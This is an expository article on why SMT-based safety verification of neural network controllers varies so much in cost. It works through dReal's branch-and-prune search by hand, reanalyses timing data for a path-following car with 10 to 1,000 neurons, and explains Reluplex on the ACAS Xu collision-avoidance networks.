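# How the Cost of Verifying Neural Network Controllers Grows with Their Size, and Why a Few Hard Queries Take Most of the Time

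## What the solver is asked, and where its time goes

A neural network controller takes measurements of a physical system, such as a car's distance from the line it should follow, and returns a control action, such as a steering command. Engineers usually train the network with an algorithm that adjusts its weights until simulated runs go well. Verifying the controller means proving that the system it controls never enters a forbidden state, whatever permitted state it starts from. One common method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The formula describes a safety violation, so if it has no solution, no violation is possible.

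The main obstacle is solving time. Bigger networks make longer formulas, and solving time grows with formula length up to a point. But length predicts solving time poorly, and a few problems in a batch of similar ones can take most of the total time. Both effects come from the way the solver searches, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The closed loop and its three queries

Take a pendulum. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, write the motion of a damped pendulum, in units that make every constant equal to one, as

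x₁' = x₂
x₂' = −sin x₁ − x₂

where x₁ is the angle from the hanging position, x₂ is the angular velocity and the prime marks a rate of change. Now put a motor at the pivot. It adds a torque u to the second equation, and a network h sets that torque from the current angle and velocity, u = h(x₁, x₂). The pendulum is the plant, control engineers' word for the physical system. Plant and controller together form a closed loop, each feeding the other. In general notation the plant obeys x' = f(x, u), and substituting u = h(x) gives

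x' = f(x, h(x)).

No outside input remains, so the starting state fixes everything that follows.

Suppose the pendulum may start anywhere within 0.2 of rest, in angle and in velocity, and must never swing past 1 radian. Simulation can't prove that it never will. Ten thousand runs from a 100 by 100 grid of starting states would catch a badly trained controller, but they would prove nothing about the states between the grid points, where a network's output can change steeply, or about what happens after each run ends. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give this as the reason safety-critical controllers need formal verification as well as good test results.

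A barrier certificate avoids the problem by replacing trajectories with conditions on states. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies the three conditions below, in the form used by Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*. The gradient ∇B lists the slopes of B in each state variable. Multiplied by the velocity f(x, h(x)), it gives the rate at which B changes along a trajectory.

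| Condition on B | Query put to the solver |
|---|---|
| B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state | Is there a starting state with B(x) > 0? |
| B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state | Is there an unsafe state with B(x) ≤ 0? |
| ∇B(x) · f(x, h(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0 | Is there a state with B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x) · f(x, h(x)) ≥ 0? |

The theorem that such a function guarantees safety dates to Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004, according to *BarrierBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on finding barrier certificates. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) gives a version of the argument. A trajectory starts where B is zero or less. To become unsafe, it must reach a state where B is positive, and because B varies continuously, it must first pass upward through zero. But B is always falling when it equals zero, so the trajectory never crosses,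 however long it runs. For the pendulum, B could be a quadratic function whose zero level is an ellipse around the hanging position, with the starting states inside and the unsafe ones outside.

Each query is the negation of its condition. If the solver answers UNSAT, no state violates the condition. If it answers SAT, it also returns a state where the condition fails. UNSAT answers to all three queries prove the closed loop safe. A SAT answer does not prove it unsafe, because a barrier certificate is only a sufficient condition for safety, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out. The fault may lie in the candidate B rather than the controller, and another candidate may pass.

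The network h appears in the third query alone. When B is a simple quadratic, the first two are questions about an ellipse and a few straight edges, and nearly all the difficulty sits in the third. Tuncali and colleagues pose that one in a slightly stronger form. They write B(x) = W(x) − ℓ, with ℓ a constant, and ask whether W fails to decrease anywhere in the region between the starting set and the unsafe set:

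Is there an x in that region with ∇W(x) · f(x, h(x)) ≥ −γ?

Here γ is a small safety margin, 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. The theorem requires the decrease only where B is zero, but they require it throughout the region. This lets them choose ℓ afterwards, because the gradient of W doesn't depend on ℓ.

An UNSAT answer usually takes longer than a SAT answer. One violating state is enough to establish SAT, and anyone can check it by putting the numbers into the formula. To establish UNSAT, the solver must rule out every state in the region. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the certificate for an UNSAT answer is a tree of cases in which every branch needs its own proof. For this reason, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent from a large batch of starting points, and begins the exhaustive part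 only if it finds none. SAT can be slow too if the only violating states occupy a tiny part of the region, but the solver can stop as soon as it finds one.

### How dReal searches

Tuncali and colleagues sent their queries to dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers that Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in *dReal* (2013). The pendulum's formula contains a sine, and neurons with the activation function tanh (a smooth curve rising from −1 to 1) add exponentials. Formulas like these are a problem in principle. Once the sine is allowed, no algorithm can decide every such formula exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the impossibility disappears if the solver may err by a small amount δ in one direction, with every variable confined to a bounded interval. It then returns one of two answers:

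- UNSAT: the formula has no solution. This answer is exact.
- δ-SAT: the formula has a solution after every condition has been loosened by δ, so that g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) ≥ −δ.

When both answers are true, the solver may return either. The error can therefore cause a false alarm, which is acceptable in a safety proof, but it cannot hide a violation. When the formula tests a proposed safety certificate, δ-SAT means that the certificate fails or that a numerical disturbance of size δ would make it fail. Gao and colleagues argue that a design so close to failure should hardly count as safe anyway.

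The search runs on boxes. A box gives each variable an interval, for instance an angle between 0.2 and 0.4 and a velocity between −0.1 and 0. Interval arithmetic turns a box into guaranteed bounds on an expression by working out the extremes of each operation in turn: [a, b] + [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and a product takes the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. dReal takes rounding errors into account as it does this, as Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, notes, so the computed range always contains the true one. The method is called branch-and-prune, and Kong and colleagues set it out in a few lines of pseudocode:

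1. Put the whole region on a stack as a single box.
2. Take a box from the stack and prune it, which means cutting away parts where interval arithmetic shows that the formula has no solution. Repeat until nothing more comes off.
3. If the box is now empty, drop it and take the next.
4. If it is not empty and the bounds are still too loose to decide within δ, split it in half along one variable and put both halves on the stack.
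5. If it is not empty and is small enough for δ, stop and return δ-SAT.
6. If the stack runs out, return UNSAT.

Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the equation x − y² = 0, for x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is between 2 and 4, the left side lies between 1 − 16 = −15 and 2 − 4 = −2. That range excludes zero, so this half contains no solution, and the solver can shrink y to [0, 2] without splitting. An UNSAT answer can be trusted only if pruning never removes a true solution. The tolerance δ is there to make the solver stop. Near a point where a condition holds with no margin, a solver with δ = 0 could keep halving boxes forever, whereas a positive δ sets a box size at which it stops.

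### One neuron by hand

A system with a single state variable shows the whole procedure. Let the plant be x' = x/2 + u, which drifts away from zero if left alone, and let the controller be one tanh neuron, u = −tanh(x). The closed loop is

x' = x/2 − tanh(x).

The system starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and it is unsafe when x is below −1.5 or above 1.5. One candidate is W(x) = x², whose rate of change is 2x(x/2 − tanh(x)). Because the system is symmetric, we only need to check positive x, where the rate of change has the same sign as x/2 − tanh(x). With γ set to zero for simplicity, the query asks whether any x in [0.5, 1.5] satisfies x/2 − tanh(x) ≥ 0.

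We first consider a solver that uses only interval evaluation and splitting, without pruning. On a box [a, b], the first term is at most b/2 and tanh(x) is at least tanh(a), so the expression is at most b/2 − tanh(a). If this bound is negative, the solver can discard the box.

| Box | Upper bound on x/2 − tanh(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.5] | 0.750 − 0.462 = +0.288 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.500 − 0.462 = +0.038 | split |
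| [1, 1.5] | 0.750 − 0.762 = −0.012 | discard |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.375 − 0.462 = −0.087 | discard |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.500 − 0.635 = −0.135 | discard |

After five boxes, the solver's stack is empty. The answer is UNSAT, so the expression is negative on the whole interval and B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. The solver split twice because the bound was loose. The expression never rises above −0.155 on [0.5, 1.5], but interval arithmetic pairs the largest x in the first term with the smallest x in the second, as if they were separate variables.

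Pruning does better here. Any solution must satisfy x ≥ 2 tanh(x), and tanh(x) is at least tanh(0.5) = 0.462, so x is at least 0.924. Repeating the calculation with each new lower bound raises it to 1.456, then to 1.794. This exceeds the box's upper bound of 1.5, so three pruning steps eliminate the box without any splits. Isolating x like this is easy with one neuron. With hundreds of neurons, each depending on every state variable, loose bounds on the other terms make it harder to isolate any one term, and the solver tends to need more splitting.

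If the unsafe boundary moves from 1.5 to 1.9, the expression is still negative everywhere, but it reaches −0.006 at the right-hand end. The margin there, the amount by which the property holds, is smaller by a factor of about 25. The network is the same single neuron as before and only the margin has changed, but evaluation and splitting now take 13 boxes. Most of the added boxes are close to 1.9. The finished proof consists of the 7 undivided boxes, while cutting the interval into equal pieces would take 21, so the solver saves some work by splitting only where it must.

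The same example shows the two other possible outcomes. On [0.5, 1.9], the solver may return δ-SAT with δ = 0.01, since −0.006 is above −0.01, but it has to return UNSAT with δ = 0.001. If the boundary moves out to 2, the query is SAT, because a single evaluation at x = 2 gives 1 − 0.964 = +0.036, which shows that the property is false.

### Number of boxes times cost per box

The total running time is, to a good approximation, a product:

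time = number of subproblems × cost of each subproblem.

In dReal, each subproblem is a box, and the solver evaluates and prunes the formula once per box. For a network with one hidden layer, the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, since each neuron adds a few multiplications and one tanh. Going from 10 neurons to 1,000 makes each box take about a hundred times longer. That slowdown is inconvenient but can be handled with faster hardware or a longer wait.

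The number of boxes is the factor that can grow exponentially. If a proof needs ten pieces along each axis, the two-state pendulum takes 100 boxes, a system with six state variables takes a million, and one with twelve takes a trillion. At a million boxes a second, the last would take eleven and a half days. Adaptive splitting avoids much of this growth in easy cases, but it can't be expected to do so in every case. Gao and colleagues proved that the δ-version of the problem, with exponentials and trigonometric functions, is NP-complete, by encoding Boolean puzzles with one real variable for each true-or-false variable. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such formula. Solvers for networks of ReLU neurons, whose output is max(0, z), can split on whether each neuron is on or off, and the exponent is then the number of undecided neurons.

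Network size also affects the number of boxes indirectly. Consider two neurons that both compute tanh(x), with output weights 1 and −1. Their sum is zero for every x, but interval arithmetic on [0, 1] bounds it by −0.76 and 0.76 because it treats the two terms as unrelated. A wide network may contain many such partial cancellations. If the looseness of the bound grows in proportion to the number of neurons n, the boxes have to be n times narrower to bring the bound below the margin. With two state variables, that means up to n² times as many boxes. The looseness depends on the weights that training produced, so two networks of equal size can need very different numbers of boxes. In the car study by Tuncali and colleagues, the controllers with 300 and 500 hidden neurons took longer to verify than the one with 1,000.

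Work outside control gives better evidence that the count matters more than the length of the formula. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) made dReal write out a proof for each UNSAT answer, with a length proportional to the number of steps in the search. They tested it on inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres. The proofs they list as successfully checked all concern formulas in six variables, and they range from 7 to 2,145,155 lines. The longest is for a polynomial formula with only 36 arithmetic operations, which took 1.74 seconds to solve. A formula with 2,767 operations, including square roots and arctangents, had a 711-line proof and took 0.14 seconds. These are selected examples and contain no neural networks, but the search procedure is the same.

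A verifier can save time by solving fewer subproblems or by solving each one faster. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the domain before splitting, and reports over 50 percent fewer subproblems and shorter running times in its experiments. The reduction made previously intractable problems verifiable on controllers for a cart with a balancing pole and for a quadrotor moving in a plane. Running time alone doesn't show which factor changed, which is a good reason to publish the number of subproblems too, as *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does.

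### Medians, means and timeouts

When the number of subproblems varies this much, running times do too, so the choice of summary statistic matters. In an invented example, five queries take 2, 3, 4, 6 and 985 seconds, for a total of 1,000 seconds.

The mean time is 200 seconds, though no query took close to that long. The median is 4 seconds, which describes a typical query well but doesn't reflect the slowest one. That query took 98.5 percent of the total time, and without it the mean would be 3.75 seconds. Doubling the solver's speed on the four easy queries would save 7.5 seconds, while doubling it on the hard query would save more than eight minutes.

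Someone with a single query to run will want the median, and perhaps the chance of a very slow run. Someone who needs all five answers before a controller can go into a vehicle will want the mean, because it reflects the total time, even though one run almost entirely determines it.

Most experiments also impose a time limit. A timeout is a run that stops at the limit without an answer. It does not establish whether the property holds, and α,β-CROWN, for example, reports it as inconclusive. With a limit of 60 seconds, the five times above would be recorded as 2, 3, 4, 6 and "more than 60". Counting the last as 60 gives a mean of 15 seconds. With a limit of 600 seconds, the mean is 123 seconds. The median is 4 seconds in both cases.

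## A path-following car with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons

In 2018, Tuncali and three colleagues at Toyota and the University of Southern California trained controllers with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons for the same steering task and timed the safety proof for each. They reported only mean times, and two of those means make up most of the total. The study is useful for examining the effect of size because the plant, the safety condition and the solver stay the same while the controller changes. The researchers described their work as a first attempt, on a model much simpler than a real vehicle.

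### The car and its controller

The plant is a Dubins car, a standard simplified vehicle that moves at a constant speed V and can only steer. Two numbers describe its position relative to a straight path. One is the distance error y, which measures how far the car is to the left of the path, with negative values on the right. The other is the angle error θ, the difference between the path's direction and the car's heading. The paper writes the equation for y in terms of the path's direction, but on a straight path the direction cancels out, leaving

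y' = V sin θ
θ' = −u

where u is the steering command. The controller sets u = h(y, θ).

Each network has one hidden layer. Every hidden neuron receives both errors and applies tanh. A single output neuron combines the results and applies tanh again, so the steering command lies between −1 and 1. A network with n hidden neurons has 4n + 1 weights and biases, so the smallest controller has 41 and the largest has 4,001.

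Tuncali and colleagues set these numbers with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries many sets of parameters in simulation and shifts its sampling towards those with the lowest scores. For the 10-neuron controller, the search ran for at most 50 rounds of 152 candidates each. The score is the sum of 100y² + 100,000θ² + 100u² over all time steps, plus a penalty for finishing far from the end of the path. After training, they froze the weights and checked informally that the car behaved reasonably on random paths.

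In the verification problem, the car starts with y between −1 and 1 and θ between −π/16 and π/16, or about 11 degrees either way. The car is unsafe if y leaves the range from −5 to 5, or if it turns almost perpendicular to the path. The solver has to check the controller in the safe states outside the starting region, which make up about 97 percent of the safe rectangle.

### From simulations to a certificate

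The barrier certificate comes from a quadratic function such as

W = ay² + byθ + cθ².

Tuncali and colleagues find the coefficients by simulating the car from random starting states. At any recorded state, y², yθ and θ² are known numbers, so requiring W to be positive and to fall along the run gives linear inequalities in a, b and c. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, finds coefficients that satisfy all of them.

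These coefficients work at the simulated states, and dReal then checks all the others. If dReal finds a state where W does not fall fast enough, the procedure simulates the car from that state, adds the new inequalities and solves the linear program again. If dReal returns UNSAT, the procedure runs a binary search for a level ℓ at which the ellipse W = ℓ encloses the starting rectangle and avoids the unsafe states, and two more dReal queries confirm that the ellipse meets these conditions. The procedure can end without a result if the linear program has no solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

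Working out the main query for this W shows where the controller matters. The rate of change of W is

(2ay + bθ) · V sin θ − (by + 2cθ) · h(y, θ),

and dReal has to show that it stays below −γ. Consider a car that is parallel to the path but off to one side, so that θ = 0. The first term vanishes and the rate is −b · y · h(y, 0). If b were zero, W would not fall at all there and the query would fail, so the ellipse has to be tilted. With b positive, the margin is essentially b · y · h(y, 0), which is proportional to how firmly the controller steers back towards the path. A controller that returns gently has a small margin along this whole line.

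The training objective probably encourages gentle returns, since it weights squared angle error a thousand times as heavily as squared distance error. How gently a particular controller returns depends on the weights CMA-ES happened to find, so adding neurons does not necessarily widen or narrow the margin.

### The timings

Tuncali and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times for each of 12 network sizes, using a different random seed for the initial simulations in each run. The seed affects which W the linear program proposes, but not the controller. All figures below are means, and the times for the linear program and the query are per execution.

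| Hidden neurons | Total (s) | dReal query (s) | Candidates tried | Linear program (s) | Finding W, total (s) | Other steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 4.25 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 43 | 12 |
| 20 | 32 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 21 | 11 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 26 | 14 |
| 50 | 49 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 35 | 14 |
| 70 | 122 | 15.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 106 | 16 |
| 80 | 43 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 28 | 15 |
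| 90 | 43 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27 | 16 |
| 100 | 35 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 21 | 14 |
| 300 | 746 | 379.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 698 | 48 |
| 500 | 643 | 379.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 536 | 107 |
| 700 | 76 | 19.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 41 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 153 | 50.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 74 | 79 |

The 300- and 500-neuron controllers took the longest to verify, although the largest has 1,000 neurons. Together they account for 68 percent of the 2,037 seconds in the 12 totals and 87 percent of the time in the query column. A query about the 1,000-neuron controller took less than a seventh as long as one about the 300-neuron controller, and the 100-neuron controller was no slower than the one with 10. The 70-neuron controller is a smaller outlier, with queries that took more than three times as long as those for 80 or 90 neurons.

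The number of candidates doesn't grow with size either. The 10-neuron controller needed three candidates on average, while the two largest nearly always passed with the first. Almost all the variation in total time comes from dReal's running time.

### A cost model based on the margin

A simple model, which is not part of the car study, can show why networks of similar size have such different query times. Let m(x) be the margin at state x, meaning the amount by which the rate of change of W lies below −γ. On a small box of width w containing x, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on this rate that exceeds the true value at x by roughly K · w. The constant K depends on how steeply the rate changes across the box and how loose the interval bounds are.

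The solver can discard the box when the excess is smaller than the margin, which happens when

w < m(x) / K.

With d state variables, a box of this width has volume (m/K)^d, so each unit of volume needs about (K/m)^d boxes. Adding these up over the region gives

number of boxes ≈ ∫ (K / m(x))^d dx.

This counts only the boxes in the finished proof. The solver also examines the larger boxes that it later splits, which roughly doubles the count. Splitting boxes in half can also leave them as little as half as wide as they could be.

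We can check this estimate on the earlier one-neuron example, x' = x/2 − tanh(x). The bound on a box exceeds the true value at the box's left end by exactly half the box's width, so K is 1/2. The integral is about 2.2 on [0.5, 1.5] and 6.3 on [0.5, 1.9], and evaluation and splitting finished with 3 and 7 undivided boxes, respectively.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, proved a result of the same form for a related problem. Their algorithm looks for the maximum of a function f by evaluating it at chosen points, and has to certify that its answer is within ε of the true maximum. It knows only a limit on how steep f can be. The number of evaluations required is nearly proportional to

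∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

If f is the rate of change of W plus γ, and ε is the smallest margin anywhere in the region, the expression in brackets equals m(x). The proof gives a lower limit as well as an upper one, so no algorithm that only evaluates f can do much better. The lower limit does not strictly apply to dReal, which can also use the formula for f.

For a region with d = 2, an area of 1 and K = 10, the proof needs 10² = 100 boxes if the margin is 1 everywhere. If the margin falls to 0.1 on a patch covering 5 percent of the area, the patch needs 100² = 10,000 boxes per unit area, or 500 boxes, and the rest needs 95. The total is about six times as many boxes, and 84 percent of them lie in that patch. If the margin instead falls to 0.01 on 1 percent of the area, that patch alone needs 10,000 boxes.

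A network with ten times as many neurons but the same K and margins still needs 100 boxes, and each box takes about ten times as long. The tolerance δ eventually limits the growth in the number of boxes, because dReal may return δ-SAT once the margin is below δ.

### How K depends on the number of neurons

The comparison assumed that K stays the same as the network grows, which need not be true. For networks with random weights, theory suggests that one part of K, the looseness of the interval bounds, grows with width, while the other, the network's steepness, may not. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates the ratio of the true output range of a randomly initialised two-layer network to the range from interval arithmetic. This ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden neurons. At 500 neurons it is 0.056, so the interval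 bounds are about 18 times too wide. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an upper limit on the steepness of random networks with smooth activation functions that does not depend on width.

If K grew like √n in the car study, the number of boxes would grow like n, because there are two state variables. The time per box also grows like n, so the query time would grow like n². A query would then take 100 times as long with 1,000 neurons as with 100, but the measured increase was 12-fold. Going from 500 to 700 neurons should roughly double the time, but the measured time fell by a factor of 20. No formula in which time only rises with n can produce that drop. A theory of random weights can predict little about the weights of a trained network, because training changes them.

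Dividing each query time by the number of neurons gives a crude index of how many boxes dReal examined. The index is 1.27 seconds per neuron for the 300-neuron controller and 0.027 for the 700-neuron one, a ratio of about 46. The model would give this ratio if K/m were about seven times larger for the 300-neuron controller over the whole region, or if its margin were 100 times smaller on less than half a percent of the region. Either seems possible for two networks trained separately, and we cannot tell from the timings alone which happened.

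The model assumes that the error in the bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, but some solvers use derivatives to get bounds whose error shrinks with the square of the width. Small margins then require much less work. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), the work needed to reach accuracy ε generally grows as a power of 1/ε with the first kind of bound, and only as the logarithm of 1/ε with the second. Optimisation researchers call the repeated splitting near the hardest point the cluster effect. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) credits Du and Kearfott with studying it first, in interval-based search.

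Pruning also reduces the work below the model's estimate. It settled the easier version of the one-neuron example without any splits. So the integral is better for showing where in the region the work concentrates than for predicting the running time in seconds.

### One trained network at each size

Tuncali and colleagues concluded that their approach "scales well" with the number of neurons. They attributed the results at 300 and 500 neurons to "occasional poor performance" by dReal, whose heuristics usually handle long queries quickly but can be slow in the worst case. Ten of the 12 rows fit this explanation, with totals of 153 seconds or less. Regardless of the results at other sizes, the 1,000-neuron result shows that dReal can prove a controller of that size safe in two and a half minutes.

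The claim about scaling is weaker, because the study apparently used only one trained network at each size. The 300-neuron and 700-neuron controllers therefore differ in both size and training run. If the 300-neuron controller happened to steer back to the path more gently, or to have larger weights that partly cancel, it would be hard to verify for reasons unrelated to its size. The 30 seeds vary only the simulations used to propose W, so even many more seeds on the same 12 controllers could not separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

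CMA-ES has to tune about a hundred times as many parameters for the largest controller as for the smallest, so the quality of the trained controllers may also change systematically with size. If it does, even a smooth trend in the verification times would partly reflect the training algorithm.

Work on image classifiers suggests that the random seed used in training can greatly affect how often a network can be verified. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten identically designed networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then tried to prove, for 100 images per network, that no small change to the image would alter the network's answer, with a limit of five minutes per image. For one size of change, the verifier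 succeeded on 54.3 percent of images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 percentage points.

The property may be false for an image without a proof, so this does not measure only solving time. A classifier also has far more inputs than the car's controller. Still, digit networks that did well on the first 50 images nearly always did well on the other 50, with correlations of at least 0.966. For networks trained on photographs of the Martian surface, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so their results depended much more on which images Le and Cao chose.

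The means also don't show whether most queries at 300 neurons were slow or only a few were. Suppose for simplicity that each of the 30 runs made one query. If every query took 379.8 seconds, the controller was consistently hard to verify. But the mean would be the same if 29 queries took 10 seconds and one took about 11,100 seconds, a little over three hours. The controller would then have been easy to verify with almost every W, and a single candidate would have caused the whole peak. Either the median (379.8 versus 10 seconds) or the standard deviation (zero versus about 2,000 seconds) would distinguish the two cases. The published figures are compatible with both, though "occasional poor performance" fits the second much better.

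Fossil, a tool that trains a small network to serve as a certificate and checks it with an SMT solver, has shown a pattern similar to the second case. In *Fossil 2.0* (2023), nine of ten runs on one system with two state variables succeeded, with a mean time of 5.64 seconds and a maximum of 45.46. The slowest run took about 90 percent of the total time for those nine. These times include training the certificate, so the solver may not account for all of the delay. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough to dominate the mean.

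Each mean in the car study also combines queries that end in a proof with queries that return a counterexample, which are usually faster. At 300 neurons, the procedure tried an average of 1.7 candidates per run, so if every run ended in a proof, about four queries in ten returned a counterexample. If the counterexample queries took no time, the final proof would have taken an average of 646 seconds at 300 neurons and 493 at 500. The true averages probably lie between these figures and the 380 seconds in the table.

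The columns also don't multiply out to the listed time for finding W. Each candidate requires one linear program and one query, so the 90-neuron row should give about 1.0 × (2.0 + 4.7) = 6.7 seconds, but the table lists 27. Some disagreement is normal, because runs with many candidates may also have had slow queries, and the product of two means then differs from the mean of the products. This can't be the main reason at 90, 700 and 1,000 neurons, where nearly every run tried a single candidate and about 20 seconds are missing. The missing time could be simulation or the overhead of starting programs. The paper's text doesn't explain the gap, and it describes the columns in a different order from the table. The gap is too small to affect the peaks at 300 and 500 neurons, but for the smaller controllers it exceeds the query time.

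Later studies report more of the detail needed to interpret such numbers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a standard deviation and a success rate with each mean over ten random initialisations. On a linear system with six state variables, Fossil took a mean of 12.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 12.05 seconds, and succeeded in only seven of the ten runs. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* reports later dReal timings on tanh networks, for which a different method was much faster.

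Measuring the effect of size itself requires several trained networks at each size. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) did this for networks that serve as barrier functions, and plotted the median and spread of running times at each size. With two inputs, the median time roughly quadrupled when the number of neurons doubled from 32 to 64. Their algorithm works differently from dReal, so the factor of four does not apply to the car.

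The same design would have been practical for the car. At the mean times in the table, the original 360 runs took about 17 hours of computing. Verifying ten controllers at each size, with 30 seeds each, would take about a week on the same machine, not counting training, if the added controllers were no harder to verify on average.

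## Collision-avoidance networks of one size with very different solving times

The car controllers differed in both size and training run. A family of 45 networks for avoiding mid-air collisions all have the same number of layers and neurons, so for a given solver, the times can differ only because of the weights or the property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. The average time per network was five minutes for one property and 50 hours for another, and five runs never finished.

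### The networks and what they should do

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified flight hardware. The developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

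The system has one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total.

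A property specifies a range of situations and a condition on the scores. For example, one property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. As with the car, the solver looks for a violation, so UNSAT means that the property holds. But these queries contain no plant, so an UNSAT answer proves only that the network never gives a particular piece of bad advice. Showing that following the network's advice prevents collisions would take a further proof about the closed loop.

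### How Reluplex postpones the hard choices

Without activation functions, such a query would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, could usually solve quickly. Simplex keeps all the equations true while it searches for values within every variable's upper and lower bounds. It picks a variable that is out of bounds and moves it back, adjusting others to compensate. If the other variables can't be adjusted to allow this, the problem has no solution.

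A ReLU neuron with input b and output f is linear on each side of zero. When it is active, b ≥ 0 and f = b. When it is inactive, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Choosing one side for every neuron turns the query into an ordinary linear program, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids making most of these choices:

1. Treat b and f as separate variables, with f ≥ 0 as the only link to the ReLU.
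2. Use simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds. If this is impossible, the current case has no solution.
3. Look for a pair that breaks the rule f = max(0, b). If there is none, return SAT.
4. Repair a broken pair by changing b or f, then go back to step 2.
5. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case with b ≥ 0 and another with b ≤ 0.
6. If every case turns out to have no solution, return UNSAT.

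Katz and colleagues illustrate the repairs with a network that has one input x and two neurons. The neurons receive b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and return f₁ = max(0, b₁) and f₂ = max(0, b₂), and the network's output is y = f₁ + f₂. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, so y is too small. Simplex raises y to 0.5 and also raises f₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. Because b₁ is still 0, f₁ no longer equals max(0, b₁). The repair raises b₁ to 0.5, and the equations then require x = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5. The second neuron needs no repair, because max(0, −0.5) is 0 and so is f₂. Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5 without splitting.

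An UNSAT query on the same network shows what a split does. The query is whether y can reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. It can't, because y is the absolute value of x.

| Case | What the bounds imply | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | f₁ ≤ 1 and f₂ ≤ 1 | 2 | split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 active | x is in [0, 1], so b₂ ≤ 0 and f₂ = 0 | 1 | no solution |
| Neuron 1 inactive | x is in [−1, 0], so f₁ = 0 and b₂ ≥ 0 | 1 | no solution |

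Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive, but the search needed only two cases. Each choice for neuron 1 narrowed the range of x enough to fix the sign of b₂, so neither branch had to split on neuron 2. If the query had limited x to between 0 and 1, the bounds would have fixed the state of both neurons from the start.

A neuron whose input can still take either sign is unstable, and only unstable neurons can require a split. Reluplex therefore tightens the bounds after every simplex step that exchanges two variables. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons often fixed the rest. When a branch fails, Reluplex also identifies which earlier split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

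General-purpose solvers had trouble with these networks. Katz and colleagues gave five solvers eight simple queries, all with the answer SAT, and a limit of four hours each. Two of the SMT solvers solved none and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, took a second each to solve the three queries that didn't require it to split, and timed out on the five that did, according to its logs. Reluplex solved all eight in 137 seconds, spending 93 of them on one query.

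Part of this speed comes from floating-point arithmetic, which is at least ten times faster than exact arithmetic. Reluplex checks its accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but this does not strictly guarantee that its answers are correct. dReal instead accounts for rounding in every bound it computes.

### Why some queries must be hard

Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The result is correct, but the proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closed.

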